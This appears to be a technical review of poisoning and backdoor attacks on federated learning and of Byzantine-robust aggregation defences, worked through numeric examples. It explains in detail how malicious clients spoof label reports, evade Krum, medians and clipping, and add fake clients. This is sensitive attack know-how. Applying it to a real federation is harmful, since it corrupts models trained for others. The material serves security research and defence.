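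QCID = Σ_c (g^c − 1/C)²

QCID stands for quadratic class-imbalance degree and is zero for a perfectly balanced group. The server picks clients one at a time. The probability of picking a client first is proportional to 1/QCID for its own data, plus a bonus for clients that the server has rarely chosen. For the m-th place, the probability is proportional to 1/QCID^m for the group with that client added. Zhang and colleagues never let QCID fall below 10⁻²⁰, to avoid division by zero.

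A malicious client can gain an advantage by claiming a uniform label distribution. An honest client that holds five of ten classes in equal amounts has a QCID of 0.1, so its term is 10. In the published settings, the bonus adds at most about 35. A client that claims exactly uniform labels has a term of 10²⁰ and will almost certainly be chosen first whenever it is available. A less conspicuous claim, with shares that alternate between 10.1% and 9.9%, gives a term of 100,000 and would still give the client about a 97% chance of being chosen first against 59 such honest clients.

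Malicious clients can help one another get selected, because a group of clients that all claim uniform labels also appears perfectly balanced. In the main experiments, 60 of 200 clients were available in each round, and the server chose ten. If 20 of the 200 were malicious and claimed uniform labels, about six would be available in an average round, and the server would choose all six. Random selection would choose one on average. A tenth of the clients could therefore form a majority of those selected in many rounds, and robust aggregation rules offer no guarantee against a malicious majority.

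Zhang and colleagues sketch an encrypted version of the method to hide label distributions from the server. Each client encrypts its label shares, and the server computes with the encrypted values. A third party decrypts only the inner products between clients' label vectors and then chooses the group. It might notice an exactly uniform vector from that vector's inner product with itself, but a slightly uneven one would look plausible.

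Fed-CBS works well with honest clients. In the most skewed CIFAR10 setting, it took 654 rounds on average to reach 45% accuracy, compared with 951 for random selection. The main experiments do not include false label distributions, so they did not measure the takeover of a round, which follows from the formula.

### What an attacker gains from true statistics

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. In federated learning, updates from honest clients gradually overwrite a backdoor, and they do so fastest early in training, when they are still large.

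Liu, Hu and Shu (2022), in *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment*, tried to make backdoors inserted early in training last longer by first helping the model to learn. The malicious clients estimated the whole population's label distribution from changes in the shared model, then adjusted their own data to match it and trained normally. This made the model converge faster, so honest updates were smaller by the time the clients inserted the backdoor, and diluted it less. The preparation is hard to recognise as an attack because it improves the model.

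The attack was tested on MNIST with 100 clients, and the server chose ten of them per round. The backdoor's success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class. The table gives the average rate over the ten rounds after the attack, which 10% of clients helped prepare.

| Population and label skew | Round 11, without preparation | Round 11, with | Round 21, without | Round 21, with |
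|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, mild skew | 95.8% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| Balanced, strong skew | 52.9% | 76.6% | 68.4% | 79.7% |
| Imbalanced, mild skew | 15.5% | 65.3% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| Imbalanced, strong skew | 48.7% | 75.1% | 70.3% | 88.1% |

The preparation made no real difference where the backdoor already worked almost perfectly. It helped most in the third setting at round 11, but most of that gain had disappeared by round 21. The results varied widely depending on which client attacked. The standard deviation was 28 points for the 65.3% figure and 41 points for the 48.7% figure.

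These results are weaker evidence for the value of label knowledge than the paper's title suggests. In the two balanced settings, the population distribution is uniform, which an attacker could have guessed. In the imbalanced settings, Liu and colleagues kept between 50% and 100% of the images in each class, so a uniform guess would still have been fairly close. The attacker also held an additional 1% of the MNIST images to fill gaps in its data, and the experiments do not separate the benefit of those images from the benefit of knowing the distribution. Knowing the distribution might matter more in a federation like FedISIC, where one of eight classes supplies half the images, but Liu and colleagues did not test such a case.

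The attack also weakened FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the weight of clients whose updates repeatedly resemble one another. At round 11, the unprepared backdoor failed against FoolsGold, while the prepared ones reached success rates of 10% to 27%. Liu and colleagues explain that faster convergence made honest updates more similar, so FoolsGold reduced their weight and gave the backdoor more influence. WoLA deliberately makes honest gradients similar, so combining it with a defence like FoolsGold could cause the same problem.

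*Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem for attackers. When each client holds only some of the classes, a backdoor trained on an attacker's own data may not work on images from the other classes. The attacker in this study therefore trains a generator to produce artificial examples of the missing classes, using the shared model to judge them. On MNIST and CIFAR10, with 100 clients of which the attacker controlled 10%, this raised the success rate of existing backdoors by 20 to 60 percentage points when labels were distributed extremely unevenly across clients.

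This attacker does not need to know how common each class is, because the generator is trained to cover all classes about equally, whatever their real frequencies. The result therefore shows that access to missing data strengthens a backdoor, but it is only indirect evidence about label statistics.

### Should the server share q or the individual reports?

WoLA cannot keep q secret from malicious clients, because every client needs it to compute its weights. If the reports are accurate, an attacker learns the population's label distribution from q before the first round and can skip the estimation step in Liu and colleagues' method. Skipping it helps the attacker little, because their estimate took less than five seconds of computation and was about as accurate early in training as later. Hiding q would therefore offer little protection against this attack, though neither backdoor paper tests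 an attacker that receives q from the server.

Individual reports reveal more, and clients don't need to see them for WoLA to work. If the server sent everyone's reports to all clients, an attacker would learn which classes are rare and which clients hold them. Mei and colleagues also design a backdoor that affects only chosen classes, and imagine a company using it against its competitors' customers. Such a company could use individual reports to decide which classes to target.

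If the server publishes reports as they arrive, the last client to report can see all the others and, under pooled counts, use them to choose the whole objective. The server should therefore collect all the reports before it reveals anything.

Even then, q reveals the honest average to the liars. If the server averages n reports and the f malicious clients know that their own average is v, they can calculate

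u = (nq − fv)/(n − f)

This comes too late to affect q if the server computes it only once. But if the server collects new reports during training, for instance when clients have gathered more data, the attackers can use u to choose their next false reports.

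## How do Byzantine-robust aggregation rules work?

A server that takes any weighted average of its clients' vectors gives each client full control over the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in two lines. Suppose the server computes Σ_i λ_i g_i, where g_i is the vector from client i and no weight λ_i is zero. If client n wants the result to be U, it sends

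g_n = (1/λ_n)(U − Σ_{i<n} λ_i g_i)

The other clients' terms cancel, and the sum equals U.

The rest of this section uses an example in which five clients each send a gradient for a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05, and a malicious one sends 100. The average of all five is 20.84. The malicious client could instead make the average exactly zero by sending −4.2.

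To hit an exact target, the client has to know the sum of the other vectors. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* calls this unrealistic in a typical federation but notes that a client can estimate the sum near the end of training, when updates change little from one round to the next. The client subtracts its own last update from the last change in the shared model and uses the remainder as the estimate. A client that only wants to ruin the model doesn't need an estimate and can simply send a huge number.

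Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad input can move an average that far. Robust aggregation rules are designed to withstand any number of bad inputs below half. The primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) treats the breakdown point as one of the field's three main concepts.

### The main rules, applied to five numbers

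The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which is 1.1 here. Whatever the fifth client sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1. The trimmed mean removes the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With f = 1, that leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which also gives 1.1.

Both rules process each parameter separately, which takes little computation, but the combined result may not resemble any client's vector. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change.

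Krum compares whole vectors. Its designers, Blanchard and colleagues, first considered a simpler rule, which picks the client's vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two malicious clients can defeat that rule together. Suppose a sixth client joins the example and sends 20.84, the average of the other five numbers. The average of all six is then also 20.84. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the six numbers than their average, so the server would pick the sixth client's number.

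Krum avoids this by leaving distant vectors out of the sum. The score of client i is the sum of squared distances from g_i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the vector with the lowest score. For the original five numbers and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours:

| Sent | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.02 |
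| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.2, 1.1 | 19,543 |

Ties go to the lowest-numbered client, so Krum returns 1.0. At most f of a vector's n − f − 2 neighbours can be Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. The proof needs at least one guaranteed honest neighbour, so the original rule requires n > 2f + 2. Six clients with two attackers just miss this condition, because 2f + 2 is also 6. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* adds one more neighbour to each score, and the rule then tolerates any f < n/2. In the six-client example, this version gives 1.0 and 1.1 scores of 0.06 each, and 20.84 a score of 1,169.

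Krum uses one client's vector and discards the others. Multi-Krum instead averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = n − f = 4, it drops the 100 and returns 1.05, the average of the honest clients' values.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all inputs. The distances are not squared, and this matters. An input pulls on the average in proportion to its distance, but it pulls on the geometric median with the same force however far away it lies. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For vectors there is no general formula, so servers approach it step by step, usually with Weiszfeld's iteration:

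y_new = Σ_i (g_i / ‖g_i − y‖) ÷ Σ_i (1 / ‖g_i − y‖)

Each step is a weighted average in which distant inputs get small weights. For the five numbers, y starts at the plain average, 20.84, and the first four steps give 6.87, 2.57, 1.44 and 1.17. Later steps approach 1.1. The input of 100 has 6% of the weight in the first step and less than 0.1% in the fourth. If y equals an input, the formula divides by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the distances.

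Karimireddy and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and shortens every client's difference from v to a maximum length τ:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ_i (g_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖g_i − v‖)

With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 99, and clipping turns the 99 into 0.5. The result is 1 + 0.7/5 = 1.14. No client can pull the result further than τ/n = 0.1 in one step. The choice of τ matters, since τ = 50 would give 11.04, while with τ = 0.01 the honest clients could hardly move the reference point. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difficulty with a related technique that clips gradients before a robust rule combines them. Fixed thresholds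 helped against some attacks and were useless or harmful against others.

An input of 100 is easy to deal with, but the malicious client can do more damage to Multi-Krum's result by sending 1.29. That value gets a lower Krum score than the honest client's 0.9, so Multi-Krum discards the honest client and returns about 1.15. The median is still 1.1.

### What a guarantee says

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the definition of robustness that later work mostly uses. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors g_1, …, g_n and any group S of n − f clients,

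‖F(g_1, …, g_n) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖²

Here ḡ_S is the average over the group and |S| is its size, n − f. If S is the set of honest clients, the left side is the squared error of the rule. The sum on the right, divided by |S|, is the variance within the group, which for gradients is the gradient dissimilarity. The squared error can be at most κ times this variance, so a smaller robustness coefficient κ is better. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

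In the example, the four honest numbers have a variance of 0.0125, and the median differs from their average by 0.05. Its squared error is 0.0025, or 0.2 times the variance. The squared error of the plain average is about 31,000 times the variance, and this ratio grows without limit as the fifth number grows.

Now suppose that the client sending 100 is honest and the one sending 0.9 is malicious. The server receives the same five numbers, so the median is still 1.1, but the honest average is now 25.8. The variance of the honest values is also much larger, at 1,834, and the median's squared error is one third of that variance.

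No rule can guarantee less than one third with five clients and one attacker. To prove the general limit, Allouah and colleagues let n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. If S consists of the clients that sent 0, its variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But S could also contain all f clients that sent 1 together with n − 2f that sent 0. Its average is then f/(n − f) and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by this variance gives

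κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

The same example shows why f must be below n/2. If half or more of the clients are Byzantine, a group of n − f could consist entirely of clients that sent 1. The rule would have to return 1 for that group and 0 for the other group, which is impossible.

The upper bound for the geometric median also has a short proof. Call the geometric median y. By the triangle inequality, the distance from y to an input in S is at least ‖y − ḡ_S‖ − ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖, and for an input outside S it is at least ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖ − ‖y − ḡ_S‖. Adding these up over all clients leaves n − f positive copies of ‖y − ḡ_S‖ and f negative ones. The total distance from y is also no larger than the total distance from ḡ_S, because y minimises it. Together these facts give

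‖y − ḡ_S‖ ≤ (2/(n − 2f)) Σ_{i∈S} ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖

The terms for inputs outside S cancel, so the bound doesn't depend on how far away the Byzantine vectors are. Squaring the inequality gives κ = 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))².

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derived better bounds for Krum and what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. That claim holds for this definition, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already bounded the error of its adapted Multi-Krum by a multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors. The following values of κ for 17 clients come from inserting n and f into the published formulas:

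| Rule | f = 2 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.15 | 0.44 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 3.9 | 432 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 2.9 | 5.3 | 52 |
| Krum | 6.7 | 8.4 | 52 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 5.3 | 8.3 | 324 |

Except in the top row, these are upper bounds, so a larger value may reflect a looser proof rather than a worse rule. Bareilles and colleagues point out that several bounds that earlier authors considered tight are loose. Still, the guarantees clearly weaken as f approaches half of n, and they are almost meaningless with eight Byzantine clients out of 17. The trimmed mean is the only rule in the table whose bound has the same order of magnitude as the lower limit when f is small. Allouah and colleagues show that nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each vector with its neighbours before aggregation, brings the other rules' bounds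 to the same order.

The coefficient κ also limits how well training can go. Let G² be an upper bound on the gradient dissimilarity throughout training, K a constant that limits how fast the gradients change, and L_min the lowest possible honest loss. After T rounds with full gradients and a suitable learning rate, Allouah and colleagues guarantee a model θ with

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4K(L(θ_0) − L_min)/T

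where θ_0 is the starting model and all honest clients count equally in L. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. The server can reduce the first term with a better rule, which lowers κ, or with more similar honest gradients, which lower G². WoLA aims at G².

The bound guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which doesn't ensure an accurate classifier. Older guarantees depend on stronger assumptions. According to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, the trimmed mean and the median achieve the best possible order of error when the objective is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. The loss of a neural network doesn't meet this condition.

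### Attacks that hide among honest gradients

If four of 17 clients flip the signs of their gradients and the honest gradients agree, the plain average keeps its direction but shrinks to about half its length, since (13 − 4)/17 ≈ 0.53. Sign flipping therefore slows training more than it misdirects it, unless the attackers also enlarge their gradients. Enlarged gradients are easier for a robust rule to exclude.

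Fall of Empires, also called inner-product manipulation, exploits the noise in honest gradients. The attackers send −ε times the honest average ḡ, with a small ε such as 0.1. If a robust rule selects this vector, the model takes a small step in the wrong direction. The attack works against Krum when the noise is large. If σ² is the expected squared length of the noise in one client's gradient, the expected squared distance between two honest gradients is 2σ², because both are noisy. The false vector contains no noise, so its expected squared distance from an honest gradient is only σ² + (1 + ε)²‖ḡ‖². With ‖ḡ‖ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.1, these squared distances are 8 and 5.2. The false vector is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, so Krum will tend to choose it.

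This doesn't contradict the guarantee for Krum, because Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the noise is small compared with the gradient. For 17 clients and four attackers, their formula requires σ to be below about a tenth of ‖ḡ‖. Larger batches reduce the noise, but gradients shrink as the model approaches an optimum, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training.

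In A Little Is Enough, the attackers count clients to work out how far from the honest mean they can go. When four of 17 clients are attackers, they estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across the honest gradients, and look for a value that five of the 13 honest clients exceed. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, this value lies 0.29 standard deviations from the mean. The four attackers and the five honest clients beyond them form a majority of nine, so the median falls on the attackers' value. With eight attackers, the distance rises to 1.2 standard deviations.

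A shift of 0.29 standard deviations is undetectable in any one round, but the attackers repeat it, and over 100 rounds it adds up to 29 standard deviations. One client's independent noise adds up to only about 10 over the same rounds, because random errors partly cancel.

Attackers can adapt Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough to settings where honest clients' data differ from one another. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that the adapted versions often outperform attacks designed for such settings.

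### Why momentum helps

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any training procedure that does not use history fails against attacks that are coordinated over time. Their remedy is momentum on the clients. Instead of its latest gradient g_i, each client sends a running average

m_i ← β m_i + (1 − β) g_i

where β is typically 0.9 or more. If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging multiplies its standard deviation by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), or 0.23 for β = 0.9. A constant shift passes through the average unchanged. To stay hidden at 0.29 standard deviations, the attackers therefore have to cut their shift to 23% of its former size.

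Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in the setting they analyse, training converges when client momentum is combined with any robust rule. Clients have to apply the momentum before aggregation. If only the server averages over time, the robust rule still receives noisy gradients, and attackers can hide in the noise as easily as before. Momentum also can't remove lasting differences between honest clients, such as those caused by label skew, because these differences persist from round to round, just as an attacker's shift does.

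Centred clipping also uses the previous round's aggregated momentum as its reference point. The server broadcasts this momentum to all clients, including malicious ones, so attackers can position their vectors relative to it and circumvent the clipping. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes such an attack, called relocated orthogonal perturbation, and shows how to redesign A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires for the same purpose.

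### Pushing in one direction for the whole of training

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, noticed that in many attacks, the malicious updates from different rounds partly cancel out. They trained a model on MNIST using the trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones, and measured the share of entries in a malicious update that changed sign between rounds. In MPAF, an attack that pushes the model towards a random one, more than 35% of the entries flipped in every round. In the attack from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, only about 10% flipped during nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error rate was high. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

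The PoisonedFL attack picks a random sign for each model parameter at the start and pushes the parameter in that direction every round. A robust rule may weaken each push, but the pushes add up. Each round, the attackers also test whether the model has been moving in the chosen direction. If it hasn't, they conclude that the server is filtering out their updates and send smaller ones.

PoisonedFL needs no information about honest clients or the server's rule. Xie and colleagues report that it broke eight defences on five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. The defences included Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. Because constant signs could expose the attack, Xie and colleagues also built a detector for them, then evaded it by flipping a small random portion of the signs in each round, which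 weakened the attack only slightly.

None of this violates the (f, κ) guarantee. As Xie and colleagues note, a bounded change in a model's parameters can still cause a large change in its error rate.

### Checking updates against clean data

The rules described so far compare clients only with one another, so they depend on an honest majority. A server that has some trustworthy examples of its own can check each update against them instead.

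In FLTrust, the server computes its own update g_0 in every round by training on a small clean dataset. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and g_0, or zero if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. The server rescales all updates to the length of g_0 and averages them with the trust scores as weights. If g_0 = (1, 0), a client that sends (0.6, 0.8) gets a score of 0.6, and one that sends (−1, 0) gets zero. A client that sends (100, 0) gets a score of 1, but rescaling turns its update into (1, 0), so the extra length doesn't increase its influence.

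Zeno scores each update by how much it would reduce the loss on a small clean batch, minus a penalty for the update's length. The server then averages the updates with the highest scores. Suppose the parameter in the example is 1.05, the clean loss is half its square and the step size is 1. The update 1.1 lowers the loss by 0.55, while the update 100 raises it by about 4,900.

In principle, such methods can work even when most clients are malicious, but they depend on the quality of the clean data. If the server's examples contain few melanomas, an honest clinic with many will appear less trustworthy than it is. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) add that a server often can't hold representative examples, because such examples may resemble clients' private data. PoisonedFL also broke FLTrust. A server with a representative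 labelled dataset would not need label reports, because it could take the training objective q from that dataset, as Hsu and colleagues do.

### The cost of guarding against too many attackers, or too few

Most rules need an estimate, f̂, of the true number of Byzantine clients, f. The trimmed mean uses f̂ to set how many values to remove, and Krum uses it to set how many neighbours to count.

If f̂ is too low, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the client at 1.2 in the example also turns malicious and sends 100. A trimmed mean that still removes only one value from each end averages 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and returns 34. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule designed for f̂ attackers may offer no protection against more. The median, which does not use f̂, still returns 1.1 in this case.

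A high estimate of the number of attackers can also make the result less accurate, even if nobody attacks. Suppose all five clients are honest, and the one that sent 100 is the only one with examples of some rare class. The server should use 20.84, but the trimmed mean returns 1.1. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, show that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate, and they prove a matching limit on how fast training can converge. Their experiments support the theory.

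Chen and colleagues extend this to any f ≤ f̂. The coefficient κ of a rule that tolerates f̂ attackers cannot be lower than

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

For 17 clients, this gives:

| True number f | Rule tolerates 2 | Rule tolerates 4 | Rule tolerates 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| 4 | no guarantee | 0.44 | 1.60 |
| 8 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 8.00 |

If two clients are malicious, preparing for eight multiplies the unavoidable worst-case error by more than seven. Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of the limit, but the constant in the proof is 84, so the formula is a better guide to how the error grows than to its size. Chen and colleagues recommend never underestimating f and keeping any overestimate small. The median doesn't require an estimate of f, but its error bound is always roughly at its highest level.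 With 17 clients and no attackers, its coefficient is 0.89, the same as the limit for a rule that tolerates eight.

These limits concern the worst case, in which honest gradients differ and the rule removes the wrong ones. If all honest gradients were identical, the error would be zero for any f̂ ≥ f. Against weak attackers, robust rules can do worse than the plain average. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves this for cases where malicious clients can only change their labels and honest data are sufficiently uneven.

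### How many clients can an attacker control?

Experiments often assume that between 10% and 40% of clients are malicious. Whether this is realistic depends on how clients join. In a federation of 17 hospitals, one hacked hospital makes up 6% of clients, but an attacker would find it hard to add a fake hospital because the members know one another. In a federation of millions of phones, an attacker would have to hack tens of thousands of devices to control even 1% of them.

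Xie and colleagues accept that an attacker could not afford to compromise a large fraction of the genuine clients in a production system, and they consider many published attacks impractical for this reason. But they argue that an attacker can add fake clients instead. Software that emulates Android phones lets one laptop pose as many devices, and each fake client receives the shared model like any other. How many fakes an attacker could enrol depends on how strictly the operator checks devices. The experiments assume one fake for every five genuine clients, which would mean 200,000 fakes in a federation with a million genuine phones.

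Large federations also train with only a few clients per round, and the condition f < n/2 must then hold among those few. If one client in six is malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least half of those chosen are malicious in about 1.5% of rounds, or roughly 31 out of 2,000. With 100 clients per round, this would practically never happen.

If only one client in a thousand is malicious, a round with 100 clients includes an attacker less than 10% of the time. False label reports would do little harm in such a federation, provided the server averages every client's shares, because the attackers could then shift q by at most 0.002 in L1 distance, by the bound derived earlier.

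## Why do uneven labels weaken these rules, and what helps?

Suppose five honest clinics, each with the same number of images, train a model together. At four of them, 60% of the images show moles and 40% show keratoses. At the fifth, 50% show melanomas, 30% moles and 20% keratoses, so melanomas make up 10% of the pooled images. For simplicity, assume the model ignores the images and learns only one score per class, and that it converts these scores into class probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, a clinic's gradient for the melanoma score is the predicted probability of melanoma minus the share of melanomas in that clinic's images.

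If the model starts with a probability of 1/3 for each class, four clinics send a gradient of 0.33 for the melanoma score and the fifth sends −0.17. The average is 0.23, so the server lowers the score and keeps lowering it until the predicted probability reaches 10%, where the average gradient is zero. The median is 0.33, and it always equals the predicted probability because most clinics have no melanomas. If the server uses the median, it therefore lowers the score in every round, and the probability tends to zero. Four of the five gradients are identical, so Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median give the same result as the median, and the only clinic with melanomas has no influence on the model.

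Real federations have milder versions of this problem. Across FedISIC's six clients, basal cell carcinoma makes up an unweighted average of 7% of each client's labels, but the median is 4%.

Attackers make the problem worse. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) divided MNIST among 20 clients. They dealt out part of the images in label order and spread the rest evenly at random. Six malicious clients used an enlarged version of Fall of Empires, with vectors seven times as long as the honest average. The table gives the model's accuracy; guessing would score about 10%.

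| Rule | 50% of images sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.8% | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| Geometric median | 91.1% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 75.0% | 15.5% |

The two rules that treat each parameter separately collapsed as the labels became more uneven. Krum and the geometric median held up here, but both fell to about 10% in the 70% setting under a different attack, bit flipping.

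### Why some error is unavoidable

Gradient dissimilarity, the variance of the honest gradients, measures how much room uneven labels leave for such errors. In the five-clinic example it is 0.061, counting the scores for all three classes. The median's squared error is 0.015, a quarter of that. Chen and colleagues proved that this is the limit, when nobody attacks, for a rule that tolerates one attacker among five clients. The server has to discount the fifth clinic's gradient because an attacker could have sent the same one.

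A similar limit applies to training as a whole. If G² bounds the gradient dissimilarity, no learning algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below (f/n)G²/4, according to a result that Wang and colleagues take from the textbook *Robust Machine Learning*.

Suppose 17 clients train a single parameter θ, and client i has the loss ½(θ − a_i)², whose gradient is θ − a_i. Thirteen clients have a_i = 0 and four have a_i = 1. If the thirteen are honest and the four are malicious, the best parameter is 0. If instead four of the thirteen are malicious and the other 13 clients are honest, the best parameter is 4/13, or about 0.31. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it must end up with the same θ. The best compromise is 2/13, where the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is 0.024 in either case. The gradient dissimilarity in the second case is 0.213, so the unavoidable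 error is one ninth of the dissimilarity.

With general n and f, the same calculation gives

‖∇L‖² ≥ f/(4(n − 2f)) · G²

which is slightly stronger than the textbook bound. The malicious clients in this example don't send anything unusual. They compute their gradients correctly, on data that happens to mislead the server.

### Attackers that imitate honest clients

The Mimic attack, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2022, exploits this ambiguity. The malicious clients choose one honest client and copy its gradient. Suppose seven of 13 honest clients send 1 for some parameter and six send −1, so the honest average is 0.08. If four attackers copy a client that sends −1, ten of the 17 values are −1 and the median becomes −1, while the plain average moves only to −0.18. A server that looks for implausible gradients will find none, because the attackers send the same gradient as an honest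 client.

In practice, Mimic mainly harms rules that select a single client. Wang and colleagues tested it on MNIST with half the images sorted and seven malicious clients out of 20. Krum's average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 48 points, while the other six rules all stayed above 92%.

A more refined attack first looks for the best honest clients to imitate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, plotted honest gradients from federations with uneven data and found that many of them cluster at some distance from the overall average, a pattern they call gradient skew. The four clinics without melanomas form such a cluster. The paper's attack, STRIKE, has two stages and assumes that the attackers know all honest gradients.

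In the first stage, the attackers compute the average and the coordinate-wise median of the honest gradients. In a skewed distribution, the median usually lies on the same side of the average as the densest region, so the line from the average to the median points towards that region. The attackers pick the n − 2f honest gradients that lie furthest along this line. Adding the f malicious vectors gives a group of n − f, which is the number of honest clients that a robust rule is designed for.

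In the second stage, the attackers place their malicious vectors at the centre of the group, then move them as far away from the honest average as they can without exceeding the group's largest pairwise distance from any member. A rule that keeps the densest n − f vectors will then keep the group and the attackers, and drop the honest clients that differ from them.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 20% malicious clients on CIFAR10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters divided by writer), and a 12-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. For CIFAR10 and the ImageNet subset, they used 50 clients and a Dirichlet parameter α of 0.5, where a smaller α means more label skew. Each cell below gives the lowest accuracy under six older attacks, followed by the accuracy under STRIKE.

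| Rule | CIFAR10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6% → 42.9% | 52.7% → 27.2% | 62.1% → 22.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% → 48.3% | 51.4% → 43.0% | 58.4% → 55.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.6% → 52.9% | 59.7% → 43.3% | 66.2% → 39.4% |
| Centred clipping | 51.0% → 50.7% | 11.4% → 8.3% | 72.1% → 18.9% |
| DnC (another outlier filter) | 60.8% → 59.2% | 59.8% → 53.4% | 75.4% → 17.6% |

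On CIFAR10, STRIKE was barely stronger than the best older attack against most of these rules. Its lead was larger on the other two datasets, where Liu and colleagues suspect that the honest gradients are more skewed. The comparison favours STRIKE somewhat, because they tried eight attack strengths and reported the most damaging. However, STRIKE also beat the older attacks in most cases at its standard strength. When they made the labels more even, STRIKE's lead shrank.

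### Mixing updates before aggregation

One remedy is to average groups of updates before applying a robust rule, which makes the honest updates more alike. In bucketing, also from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, the server randomly shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to the robust rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself.

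Neither method can protect a class that only one of five clients holds, so the clinic example must change to show the benefit. Suppose there are seven honest clinics: four have no melanomas, and melanomas make up 50% of the data at each of the other three. The true pooled share of melanomas is 21.4%.

When set up for two attackers, NNM averages each clinic without melanomas with three like itself and one that has them, which gives a share of 10%. It averages each clinic that has melanomas with two others that do and two that don't, which gives 30%. The median of the seven averages is 10%. With buckets of two, the result depends on the shuffle. It is 25% in 23 of the 35 equally likely arrangements and 12.5% in the other 12, for an average of 20.7%.

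| Method | Melanoma probability the model learns | Attackers it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 21.4% | 0 |
| Median | 0% | 3 |
| Buckets of two, then median | 20.7% | 1 |
| NNM for two attackers, then median | 10% | 2 |

In this example, the method that comes closest to the true share also tolerates the fewest attackers. Bucketing spreads attackers as well as rare classes. In a large federation where 30% of clients hold a class, about 51% of random pairs include at least one such client. Likewise, if 30% of clients are malicious, about 51% of pairs include at least one attacker. With buckets of two, the share of attackers a rule can withstand therefore falls from one half to one quarter in the worst case.

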